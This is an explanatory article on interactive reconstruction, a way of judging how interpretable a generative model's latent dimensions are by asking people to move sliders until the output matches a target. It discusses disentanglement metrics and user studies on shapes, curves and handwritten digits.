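# Interactive reconstruction: probing generative models by adjusting latent controls to match a target

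## Latent codes, sliders and the idea of matching a target

Interactive reconstruction is a task in which a person adjusts the controls of a generative model until the model's output matches a target. A generative model is a program that produces new outputs, such as images or curves, that resemble the examples in its training data. Many such models build each output from a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the controls are often sliders that change those numbers. Researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction use the task to test whether people can work out what the numbers do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task under that name.

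### From a list of numbers to an image

The generator is the part of the model that turns a latent code into an output. It is a function that might, for example, take five numbers and return an image of several thousand pixels. Each number in the code is a latent dimension, and the set of all codes the model can take is its latent space. A small change to one number usually makes a small change to the image, so a slider is a natural control.

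The source of the codes depends on the kind of model. In an autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses each training image into a code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. The two are trained together to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, so a code of ten numbers can keep only what matters most for rebuilding it. After training, the decoder serves as the generator. This training does not control where the codes end up in latent space, so some slider settings may fall in regions the decoder was not trained on.

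Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, added a constraint that deals with this. In their variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a range of plausible codes for each image, usually as a mean and a spread for every dimension, and the decoder works from a code drawn at random from that range. Training balances the accuracy of the rebuilt image against a penalty that grows as the encoder's range departs from a fixed reference distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero in each dimension. The penalty pulls the codes into one region around zero, so a slider from about −3 to 3 covers most of them. VAEs are reputed to have more interpretable dimensions than plain autoencoders, and Ross and colleagues set out to test this claim.

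A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the generator receives random numbers as its code. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between improving those estimates and changing the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher probabilities. The code has no meaning until the generator learns to use it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it does acquire meaning by moving in a straight line between two codes, which turned a handwritten 1 into a 5. A basic GAN has no direct way to recover the code for a given photograph, so an experimenter who wants a target with a known code has to use one of the generator's own outputs.

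### Two ways to control a rectangle

None of these training procedures requires each number to control a single recognisable property. For example, two models might each draw rectangles using two sliders. In model A, slider 1 sets the width and slider 2 sets the height. In model B, the width is slider 1 plus slider 2, and the height is slider 1 minus slider 2.

A user starts from a 4 by 4 square and has to produce a rectangle 8 wide and 2 high. In model A this takes two moves, one per slider. In model B the square corresponds to slider settings of 4 and 0. A user who sets the width first might raise slider 1 to 8, which gives an 8 by 8 square. Reducing the height to 2 then means raising slider 2 to 6, which also increases the width to 14. The correct settings are 5 and 3, but a user who hasn't worked out how the sliders combine will find little in the picture to suggest them.

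Model A's latent space is disentangled, meaning that each dimension changes one meaningful property, while Model B's is entangled. Both models can draw exactly the same rectangles, so they differ only in their controls. Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) point out in *GANSlider* that, on face images, an entangled dimension might change hairstyle and skin tone together.

This definition depends on what counts as "meaningful". A patient user of model B could come to think of slider 1 as "size" and slider 2 as "wide or tall", and then use it quite well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that there is no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement. They also proved that unlabelled data cannot determine which dimensions are the meaningful ones. Any latent space with two or more statistically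 independent dimensions can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new dimension depends on every old one, while the overall distribution of codes stays the same. A generator adjusted to the remixed codes produces the same outputs with the same frequencies.

Suppose the rectangles' widths and heights vary independently around their averages, with the same bell-shaped spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same when rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated axes are the sum and difference of width and height, so model B, suitably rescaled, fits the collection of rectangles exactly as well as model A.

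The theorem covers arbitrary models, but real architectures and datasets have biases that might favour the disentangled version. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

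### Looking at one dimension at a time

Without labels, somebody has to look at what each dimension does. The standard tool is the latent traversal, a row of outputs made by varying one latent dimension and holding the others fixed. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) applies it to galaxy images by encoding one image, changing one number of its code in steps, decoding after each step and placing the results side by side. With one of the models tested, the galaxy's radius changed along one of the rows.

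*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) sorts the dimensions of its VAEs into those that change nothing visible, those that change one property cleanly, and those that encode a property only as a group. Two dimensions can also duplicate each other. Sweeping a dimension over too narrow a range can make it appear to do nothing even when it works, while too wide a range produces images that the model would hardly ever generate. The customary range is −3 to 3, but some dimensions in that work had a much smaller spread than others, so the sweep instead ran from 1.5 times the smallest value to 1.5 times the largest value found in a batch of 128 images.

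A larger gap is that traversals never show two dimensions changing together. With five dimensions and seven steps for each, the traversals from one starting image contain 35 pictures, while the same steps allow 16,807 combinations. The missing pictures matter when dimensions interact. Ross and colleagues used curves made of a straight line plus a wave, and participants found changes in the wave's frequency very hard to detect when its amplitude was low. A traversal of frequency starting from a nearly flat wave would show seven nearly identical curves, even though frequency is a clear property. In one of their VAEs, two dimensions each moved a shape diagonally, so a user has to adjust both to move it straight sideways, which is not clear from either row alone.

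A second approach is to show one group of outputs with very low values in a dimension and another with very high values. The other dimensions vary freely within each group, which guards against an unrepresentative starting image but leaves viewers to guess what the outputs in each group have in common. This approach also fails for cyclic properties such as rotation, because a shape rotated by almost nothing looks the same as one rotated by almost a full turn.

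Live sliders let a person change any dimension and watch the output respond. The user can turn the amplitude up and then vary the frequency to see how the two interact. Ross and colleagues prefer presenting dimensions together in this way, citing research on cognitive load which holds that interacting elements are harder to understand when explained separately. But free play yields no score. A user may come away with a confident and mistaken account of a slider, and a researcher has no measure for comparing two models. Free play also becomes impractical when there are too many sliders. A code in StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, has 512 numbers, and in *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe manual adjustment as infeasible once there are hundreds of sliders.

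### Ranked directions from principal components

One remedy is to give sliders to a few well-chosen directions, each a fixed combination of latent dimensions that changes together. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found such directions with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. StyleGAN2 first passes its random code through a small network to get a second list of 512 numbers, called *w*, and *w* steers the rest of the generator. Härkönen and colleagues drew a million random codes, computed *w* for each and ran PCA on the results. The first component is the direction of greatest spread among the million points, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on down to the 512th. Editing an image then follows a simple formula:

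*w*′ = *w* + *Vx*

The columns of *V* are the components, and *x* lists the slider positions, which all start at zero. The computation took about two minutes on a desktop computer and needed no labels.

The ranking of the components is informative. Härkönen and colleagues found that the first 100 components held 85% of the variance in the face model, and that large changes of viewpoint and layout stayed within about the first 20 in every model they examined. When they froze the first eight components and randomised the other 504 in a model of cat pictures, the pose and camera angle held roughly steady while the cat and its background changed, whereas almost everything changed when they froze eight arbitrary directions instead.

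However, a component's rank measures how much the codes vary along it. PCA on *w* doesn't use the images or the words people have for them, and there is no reason to expect the properties people name to be orthogonal. In the face model, the first component controlled apparent gender fairly cleanly, but the second mixed gender with head rotation. The eleventh changed hair colour when applied to only two of the generator's layers. A high-ranked direction can therefore be harder to name than a much lower one.

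Some of the mixing plausibly comes from the training photographs. Making a car look sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. A slider's effect could also depend on the starting image. One that added wrinkles to adult faces did almost nothing to a child's, so a slider name learned from one face may not describe its effect on another.

Some peer reviewers of *GANSpace* (2020) were concerned that the directions PCA finds are not necessarily the right ones, but the NeurIPS meta-review accepted the paper because the directions work in practice. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) judged the resulting edits to be of high quality but sometimes highly entangled. They got cleaner edits from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead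 of those with the most spread. Independence alone does not guarantee that each direction controls a single property, however. Härkönen and colleagues had already measured their principal components as very nearly independent, and the components still mixed properties. Similarly, the axes of the round cloud of rectangles are independent whichever way the cloud is turned.

Naming the directions is a separate step from finding them. For *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), people described what changed along each direction, and a further procedure was needed to split their descriptions into single concepts. The two steps are also separate in work on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step and have largely replaced GANs for generating images from text. For *SliderSpace* (2025), Gandikota, Wu and colleagues generated about 5,000 images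 from one prompt and ran PCA on numerical summaries of their content. They then trained a small add-on to the model for each component, to act as its slider. Afterwards, a language model named the sliders by comparing pairs of images.

### Matching a target

Interactive reconstruction gives users a target to match with the sliders instead of letting them explore freely. The experimenter picks a latent code, runs it through the generator and shows the result as the target. The user sees a second output, made from a different code, and moves the sliders until the two match closely enough. If the sliders control the whole code, some setting will reproduce the target exactly. If they control only a few directions, the experimenter has to make the target by shifting the starting code along those same directions to keep the target reachable. A photograph from outside the model might have no matching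 setting, so a user's failure to reproduce it would be little evidence of how well they understand the controls.

If the target is flatter than the current output, a user who knows that slider 2 sets the height can move that slider down, while a user who doesn't know this has to experiment. Over a series of targets, the difference should appear in the completion rate (the share of targets a user brings within the required distance), the time taken and how far the user moves the sliders.

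Any such result depends on the model, the interface and the person. Model A gives better scores than model B because its controls are simpler. Model B might give better scores if each slider showed a preview of the image that moving it would produce. And a user who spots the sum and the difference will score better than one who does not, on the same model and the same screen. Ross and colleagues kept the form of the task fixed and compared models, while Dang and colleagues used one face model and compared several slider layouts. Dang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of study depend on each other, since a poorly understood interface can bias a comparison of models.

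The person's strategy is the hardest of these influences to hold constant. Ross and colleagues showed participants a running percentage of agreement with the target. Some participants who could not make sense of a model stopped thinking about what the sliders meant and adjusted each one in turn until the percentage peaked. This can succeed without any idea of what the sliders do, so a completed target is weak evidence of understanding unless the record of moves supports it. Dang and colleagues did not show a running percentage for this reason.

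## Sliders on synthetic data with known answers

To test whether target matching measures understanding, Ross and colleagues needed models that they already had reason to rank from hard to easy. They started with synthetic data, which consisted of simple shapes and curves that a computer generates from a few known settings. A researcher can build a model whose sliders are exactly those settings and check whether people do better with it than with models that learned their own latent dimensions.

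### One question, step by step

The task needs a generator *g*, a collection of latent codes to draw from, a distance *d* between two outputs, a distance threshold *ε* and a time limit *T*. Every question follows the same steps:

1. The program draws two latent codes at random, *z* and *z*′.
2. The screen shows the current output, *g*(*z*), and the target, *g*(*z*′), along with the distance between them.
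3. The user moves the sliders. Each slider changes one number in *z*, and the output and the distance update immediately.
4. The question is complete once *d*(*g*(*z*), *g*(*z*′)) ≤ *ε*.
5. A user who has tried for time *T* without success may skip to the next question.

For the synthetic data, Ross and colleagues set *T* to 30 seconds and *ε* to 0.1, which appeared to participants as a goal of 90% agreement. The clock stopped whenever a participant did nothing for more than three seconds. Both codes came from examples outside the training data, and each slider covered the full range of its dimension in those examples, so every target was reachable.

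The program saved the latent code and the remaining error every tenth of a second while the user moved a slider, and whenever they reversed direction or switched sliders. This log is detailed enough to replay nearly everything a participant did. The project's code repository, *interactive reconstruction*, includes the trained models and a browser version of the task.

Ross and colleagues used five main measures:

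- Completion rate counts every skipped target as missed.
- Response time is the average time spent on a question.
- Slide distance is the total movement of all the sliders, in slider widths. Moving one slider from end to end and then halfway back counts as 1.5.
- Error AUC (area under the curve) adds up the mean squared difference between output and target over the whole attempt. A user who gets close quickly has a small total, while one who wanders far from the target has a large one.
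- Rated difficulty is the user's own score from 1 to 7, given after finishing all the questions for a model.

Error AUC depends on the scale of the data, so its values for shapes and curves aren't comparable. It also stops growing when a user skips, so someone who gives up early can score better than someone who works slowly towards the answer.

### Why matching might measure understanding

Ross and colleagues expected understanding to make people faster and more reliable at the task. They also expected people to learn the sliders' meanings through use, provided the sliders were meaningful.

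The reasoning behind the slider interface drew on earlier research into how people learn from explanations, which found that people form more accurate ideas of a system when an explanation is complete and contains nothing false, even if that makes it more complicated. A slider interface meets both conditions, since the user can try any setting and see the generator's real output each time. It also presents the dimensions together rather than one at a time.

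In interactive reconstruction, the sliders are both the explanation and the means of answering. Many other tests of interpretability put an explanation in one part of the screen and a multiple-choice question in another, so a participant in a hurry can ignore the explanation and guess. Interactive reconstruction also gives continuous feedback, whereas a multiple-choice test at best tells participants after each answer whether they were right.

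### Shapes, curves and three models

The first dataset was *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a standard collection for testing disentanglement. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shapes come in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears once, which makes 737,280 pictures.

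Ross and colleagues created the second dataset, Sinelines, to see whether the results would carry over from pictures to curves. Each curve has 64 points and combines a straight line with a wave:

*x*ₜ = *z*₁*t* + *z*₂ + *z*₃ sin(*z*₄*t* + *z*₅)

Here *t* is the position along the curve. The five settings are the line's slope (*z*₁) and intercept (*z*₂), and the wave's amplitude (*z*₃), frequency (*z*₄) and phase (*z*₅), which shifts the wave sideways. The slope varies evenly between −1 and 1, the intercept follows a bell curve, and the phase varies evenly over a full cycle. Amplitude and frequency both follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small values are more common than large ones.

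The two datasets needed different distance measures. Most of a dSprites picture is black, so a simple count of matching pixels would give high agreement to almost any pair. Ross and colleagues instead divided the total difference in brightness by the total brightness of both pictures:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ| / Σ(|*x*ᵢ| + |*x*′ᵢ|)

Two identical squares, each 10 pixels wide and offset by one pixel, differ in 20 pixels out of a combined area of 200, so their distance is 0.1, just close enough to pass. Two shapes that do not overlap have a distance of 1 however near they are, so the agreement figure gives no guidance until they overlap. For Sinelines, the distance is the share of the 64 points at which the two curves differ by more than 0.5.

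On each dataset, participants worked with a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model, all with five latent dimensions. The ground-truth model's sliders controlled the settings that generated the data. For Sinelines, Ross and colleagues used the dataset's formula as the generator. For dSprites, they trained a decoder to draw each picture from its true settings.

### Two scores for disentanglement

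Because the true settings were known, Ross and colleagues could also score each model without asking anyone to use it. They chose two common scores, both of which compare the latent dimensions with the true settings, called factors.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed the first, known as DCI after its three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a separate predictor for each factor, using the latent code as input, and notes how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. For dimension *i*, these contributions become shares *P*ᵢ that add up to 1. The dimension's disentanglement score is then

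*D*ᵢ = 1 − *H*(*P*ᵢ)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A dimension that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The model's score is an average that gives more weight to the dimensions that contribute most. In the rectangle example, model A scores 1 because each slider controls width or height alone. Model B scores 0 because both of its sliders are equally useful for predicting width and height.

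The second score is the mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor *v*, the researcher finds the most informative dimension, *a*, and the second most informative, *b*, and calculates

[*I*(*a*; *v*) − *I*(*b*; *v*)] / *H*(*v*)

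Dividing by *H*(*v*), the total uncertainty about the factor, keeps the result between 0 and 1. MIG is the average of this result over all the factors. It is high only when each factor has one dimension that is far more informative about it than any other.

MIG can be much harsher than DCI. Suppose two of five dimensions each mix horizontal and vertical position equally, like the diagonal sliders in the dSprites VAE. Each would get about 0.57 for disentanglement under DCI, because it is unrelated to the other three factors. But the two dimensions are equally informative about horizontal position, so the MIG gap for that factor is zero, as it is for vertical position. This may partly explain why that VAE scored 0.40 on DCI and only 0.09 on MIG.

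Both scores depend on how they are computed as well as on the model. Eastwood and Williams scored the same VAE at 0.67 with one type of predictor and 0.86 with another. Both scores can also be too high. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) show that two dimensions can jointly reveal a factor that neither reveals alone. Similarly, if a hallway light has a switch at each end, you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on. MIG measures dimensions one at a time, so it doesn't detect this kind of entanglement. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found that DCI's disentanglement score can be perfect even when a code has lost nine of its ten factors.

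These flaws matter less for the ranking that Ross and colleagues needed, because such flaws would make an entangled model look better than it is, and the autoencoders scored very low anyway. Joshi and colleagues also found that DCI can be too low when factors are correlated, but the factors in dSprites and Sinelines are independent.

The VAEs have a different problem. Eastwood and Williams note that a single ordinary dimension cannot accurately capture a circular factor, because the two ends of the dimension would have to meet. Rotation in dSprites and phase in Sinelines are both circular, so a VAE with five dimensions for five factors has little chance of a perfect score.

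### Results with the sliders

Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned 15 to each combination of two datasets and three tasks. The tasks were interactive reconstruction and two versions of a simpler guessing task. Each person worked with all three models in random order. Interactive reconstruction had five targets per model, so every row below comes from 15 people and 75 attempts.

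| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) | Slide distance | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.93 | 55.8 | 13.6 | 81 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.20 | 60.1 | 12.8 | 97 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.20 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 49 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.87 | 163.5 | 7.5 | 99 |
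| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.07 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 53 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 52.0 | 5.8 | 70 |

On both datasets, models with higher disentanglement scores had higher completion rates. With the dSprites autoencoder, participants matched about 11 of 75 targets, and nearly all participants gave it the maximum difficulty rating. With the ground-truth model, they matched about 56 and moved the sliders less than half as much.

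The VAEs had the same DCI score on both datasets, but participants found the dSprites VAE almost as difficult as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the ground-truth model. A pilot study in which three graduate students thought aloud suggests a reason. The student using the Sinelines VAE quickly found one slider for slope and another for vertical position, and had trouble only with the wave. The student using the dSprites VAE had to deal with the diagonal sliders, which also moved the shape unevenly.

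The Sinelines distance measure may also have helped. If the target's wave has an amplitude below 0.5, a straight line with the right slope and intercept always stays within 0.5 of it and counts as a complete match. Given how the amplitudes are distributed, this applies to about 39% of the curves in the dataset. A user who understood the slope and intercept sliders and knew how to flatten the wave could solve those questions without understanding frequency or phase.

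The dSprites VAE results also show why no single measure is enough. Participants completed more than three times as many targets with the VAE as with the autoencoder, yet its error AUC was slightly higher because they spent longer on each question, which gave the error more time to add up.

### Guessing the value of one dimension

For comparison, the other 60 participants did a task closer to existing tests of interpretability. They saw one output and had to say whether a latent dimension was low, medium or high. One version showed latent traversals as an aid, and the other showed groups of example outputs at each level. Participants answered two questions about each dimension and learned the correct answer after each one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

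This task did not clearly distinguish the models. On dSprites with grouped examples, participants were right 61% of the time for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the ground-truth model. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder, 67% for the VAE and 65% for the ground-truth model, and they rated the autoencoder the easiest. Participants' confidence in their answers was almost the same for all three models, so confidence ratings would not have exposed the problem.

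Circular factors explain part of this odd result, since their "low" and "high" examples look nearly alike. In dSprites, even a "medium" rotation helped little because it meant roughly half a turn, which leaves a square or an ellipse looking almost the same, so only the heart showed the change clearly. Accuracy was near chance on rotation and phase but approached 100% on shape, size and slope. With a live slider, rotation is easy to recognise because the user can watch the shape turn.

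By contrast, the autoencoder's "high" examples on Sinelines tended to resemble one another, as did its "low" ones, so participants could answer by picking the group that looked most like the curve in question. The pilot participants described doing this. One started by forming hypotheses about what each dimension meant but found them irrelevant to choosing an answer.

Small details of the display also affected how well participants did. In traversals of the dSprites ground-truth model, they had trouble with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but answered almost perfectly on vertical position, which is no more complicated.

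Ross and colleagues designed the guessing task to lack the features they considered important. It showed only part of the model, presented dimensions separately, kept the explanation apart from the question and gave feedback only after each answer. Because the two tasks differed in all these ways at once, the comparison cannot show which difference made interactive reconstruction work better.

### How strong the validation is

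The argument for the task assumes that the ground-truth model is easier to understand than the autoencoder. DCI and MIG give this assumption limited support, because they measure agreement with the same factors that define the ground-truth model. The pilot study provides more independent evidence. On the first question with the dSprites ground-truth model, one student correctly named what all five sliders did. The same student could not work out what the autoencoder's sliders did. However, only three people took part in the pilot, and phase shows that factors convenient for generating data are not always convenient for people.

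Zana Buçinca and colleagues instead validated tests of interpretability by how well they predict performance on a practical task. Ross and colleagues object that researchers seldom have access to the real task and have to use a stand-in, so they end up checking whether "one proxy predicts another". The objection is fair, but their own approach provides little evidence about whether a model with a high completion rate would help a scientist or a doctor. It shows that the reconstruction task can detect a difference they had built in.

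Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across all their experiments, including later ones with handwritten digits. At the usual 5% level, about 22 tests would look significant by chance if there were no real differences, so the researchers treated a result as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.00011 (0.05 divided by 435).

The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model passed this threshold on both datasets. The VAE's completion rate did not differ significantly from either of the others. No difference in slide distance or response time passed, and neither did the autoencoder's surprising lead in the Sinelines guessing task (*p* = 0.003). The firmer conclusion about that task is that the ground-truth model did not show the expected advantage. With only 15 people per group and such a strict threshold, the study could easily have missed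 real differences. Comparing two reasonably good models would probably require many more participants.

Ross and colleagues also considered whether people might do better with some models only because those models had fewer outputs to search. A model that reproduces new examples accurately can probably produce a wider variety of outputs, which gives a user moving sliders at random more ways to go wrong. The Sinelines ground-truth model is strong evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because it can reproduce every curve in the dataset exactly and still had the highest completion rate. But on dSprites, the autoencoder reproduced pictures most accurately and the ground-truth model least accurately, the reverse of their order in completion rate. A smaller range of outputs could therefore explain some of the ground-truth model's lead on dSprites.

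## Handwritten digits and the question of understanding

In the experiments on shapes and curves, Ross and colleagues knew in advance which model should perform best, because its sliders were the settings that had generated the data. Real data don't include such settings, which researchers need to compute DCI or MIG. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) points out that disentanglement scores therefore only work on synthetic datasets. Ross and colleagues therefore turned to MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each image is labeled with its digit, but not with the digit's slant, width or thickness.

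Several kinds of model had a reputation for learning meaningful dimensions, and Ross and colleagues tested whether users found those dimensions meaningful. In one study, 105 Mechanical Turk workers each used a single model. In another, ten computer science students each used three models while describing their thinking aloud.

### What the newer models add

The plain autoencoder and the VAE were joined by three models designed to have clearer dimensions. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with a heavier penalty on dimensions that depend on each other. Chen and colleagues, who also devised MIG, split the VAE's usual penalty into three parts. One part grows with how much a code reveals about which training image it came from. Another grows as the distribution of each single dimension departs from the bell curve. The remaining part is the total correlation:

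TC = KL( *q*(*z*) ‖ ∏ⱼ *q*(*z*ⱼ) )

Here *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes across the training data. The product on the right is the distribution the codes would have if each dimension kept its own distribution but varied independently of the others. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If one dimension tends to be high whenever another is high, the total correlation is above zero.

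The earlier β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty by a number β, but high values of β also remove useful information about the image from the code. The β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation, and Ross and colleagues set the multiplier to 10. Chen and colleagues, who developed the β-TCVAE, found that it got higher MIG scores than the β-VAE on synthetic data. But Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone cannot identify the dimensions that people find meaningful.

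The semi-supervised β-TCVAE also has a separate control for the digit, a set of unlabelled buttons. During training, the decoder receives the image's label along with the code, so the code can carry little information about the digit and describe the handwriting instead. The "five-dimensional" version had five sliders as well as the digit buttons, for a total of six controls.

InfoGAN is a GAN, so it lacks the VAE's penalty and needs another way to make its code meaningful. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) splits the generator's input into random noise and a short code, and trains an extra network to predict the code from the finished image. The generator is trained to make that prediction accurate, so its images have to depend on the code. On MNIST, the code consisted of a ten-way switch and two continuous dimensions. The model learned without labels to use the switch mostly for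 the digit. After the researchers matched each switch position to a digit, the switch classified images with a 5% error rate. The two continuous dimensions controlled rotation and width.

### Results at five and ten dimensions

Ross and colleagues adapted the task for digits. Each MTurk worker had seven targets, could skip one after 45 seconds of trying, and could type a name beside each control. The program made every pixel either black or white and calculated how well the two digits overlapped:

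agreement = (pixels in both digits) / (pixels in at least one digit)

Ross and colleagues set the pass mark at 75% after asking pilot users to say when an image seemed close enough to the target.

Each row below is based on data from 15 people. The last column gives the model's own error when it encodes and rebuilds images it was not trained on. InfoGAN has no figure in that column.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) | Model's rebuilding error |
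|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.60 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.87 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.67 | 21.3 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.00 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 | 3.40 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.27 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 | 4.40 | 7.6 | 20.7 |

The completion rates follow the order that research on disentanglement would predict, except that the ordinary VAE did no better than the autoencoder. The β-TCVAE looks worse on error AUC than on completion rate because a few people had extremely high error AUCs. Its median error AUC was 10.5, compared with 14.5 for the autoencoder.

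The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. Between the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model, only the difference in error AUC met the study's strict significance threshold of *p* < 0.00011. The differences in completion rate (*p* = 0.0006) and difficulty (*p* = 0.001) did not.

Doubling the number of dimensions seems to have hurt the autoencoder more than the semi-supervised model. The autoencoder's error AUC tripled, while the semi-supervised model's rose only slightly. Ross and colleagues took this as a sign that extra dimensions affect interpretable models less. But the autoencoder also made more use of its extra dimensions. Its own reconstruction error fell by more than half, while the semi-supervised model's hardly changed, and students wrote "nothing" beside three of the semi-supervised model's ten sliders. Ross and colleagues attribute such idle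 sliders to the total correlation penalty. The ten-dimensional semi-supervised model was therefore not much more complex than the five-dimensional one, although users still had to find out which sliders to ignore.

### What people called the sliders

The ten students each used an autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised model, in random order. Five used five-dimensional models and the other five used ten-dimensional ones. They worked on each model for up to seven targets or ten minutes, then rated how well they understood its dimensions.

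On average, only one in five students named any given slider of the autoencoder. In the five-dimensional version, students gave four names in total, each to a different slider: "791", "thickness", "rotate" and "stretch".

The semi-supervised model did much better. Four students labelled the digit buttons "number", "digit" or "class". The five labels for one slider were "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which all plausibly describe the same leaning movement. Students didn't agree on what another slider meant, and their labels included "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". In the ten-dimensional version, all five students called one slider "thick" or "thickness".

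Students also gave the β-TCVAE's sliders plenty of names, but many described one digit turning into another. Two people labelled the same slider "6-7" and "7-6?", and another slider was "3-5-6" to one person and "3-5-blob" to another. These labels agree, so the students had noticed something real. However, a slider that turns a 3 into a 5 is hard to use on a target that is neither. The labels suggest that the β-TCVAE had mixed the digit with the handwriting style, which the semi-supervised model's training was meant to prevent.

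The students' ratings were consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the five-dimensional semi-supervised model at 3.6 and the autoencoder at 1.4. The semi-supervised model's rating fell to 2.4 with ten dimensions. Nobody claimed to understand the semi-supervised model completely, though some did claim this for the ground-truth models of shapes and curves.

The labels people give sliders are an imperfect test of understanding. One student felt they had a physical understanding of what some β-TCVAE sliders did but had no word for it, so a missing label does not always mean a lack of understanding. The experimenters also used their own judgment to decide which labels agreed, and only five people labeled each version of a model.

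### Two ways to reach a target

The students used two strategies. When they understood the sliders, they started with the ones they knew, moved each in the right direction by about the right amount, and could finish in a single pass. One student said that with the semi-supervised model they had it "down to a more exact science".

When students couldn't make sense of the sliders, they relied on the match score, moving one slider at a time until the score peaked and often cycling through all the sliders several times. Most did not start out this way. One worked hard to find meanings in the autoencoder's sliders before giving up and "finicking with the dials". Another found watching the score less mentally demanding because it left enough attention to hold a conversation. This may be why the models differed less in rated effort than in frustration.

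Score-watching works because the score supplies the information the user lacks. A user who leaves each slider where the score is highest never makes the match worse, and several small gains may be enough to pass. Take the rectangles from the introduction. In model B, the width is slider 1 plus slider 2, and the height is slider 1 minus slider 2. Suppose the user starts from the 4 by 4 square, the 8 by 2 target has the same centre, and the screen shows the overlap score used for MNIST.

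The score starts at 33%. Moving slider 1 either way lowers it, so the user puts that slider back. Raising slider 2 from 0 to 2 produces a 6 by 2 rectangle and a score of 75%, which is enough to pass. The user can get this far without noticing that slider 2 makes the rectangle wider and flatter at the same time. But moving either slider alone now lowers the score, so the search stops there, even though an exact match needs only one more unit on each slider. This user would fail with the 90% pass mark from the earlier experiments.

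Psychologists have found a similar gap between control and knowledge. In a task devised by Berry and Broadbent, people set the number of workers in a simulated sugar factory and try to keep production near 9,000 tons. Output depends on the workers, the previous output and a small random error, but participants are not told the rule. *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* describes how researchers score control and test conscious knowledge with separate questions. According to *Complex Problem Solving*, Berry and Broadbent found that the people who controlled the system best could do so without explicit knowledge of how it worked. *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* reports a correlation of around 0.41 between knowledge and performance, which means knowledge accounts for only about 17% of the variation in performance. Image sliders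 respond immediately and without random error, so the link may be stronger there, but that isn't certain.

Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, cite evidence that people with a narrow goal learn less about the overall structure of a new environment. Matching one image is a narrow goal, so some users might learn more about a model by playing freely with its sliders.

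### Understanding or an easier search

Ross and colleagues nevertheless argue that the task measures understanding, and that doing it helps people understand a model. They accept that people often overestimate their understanding, but overconfidence would not explain why different students felt they understood the same models, or why they independently gave some sliders similar names.

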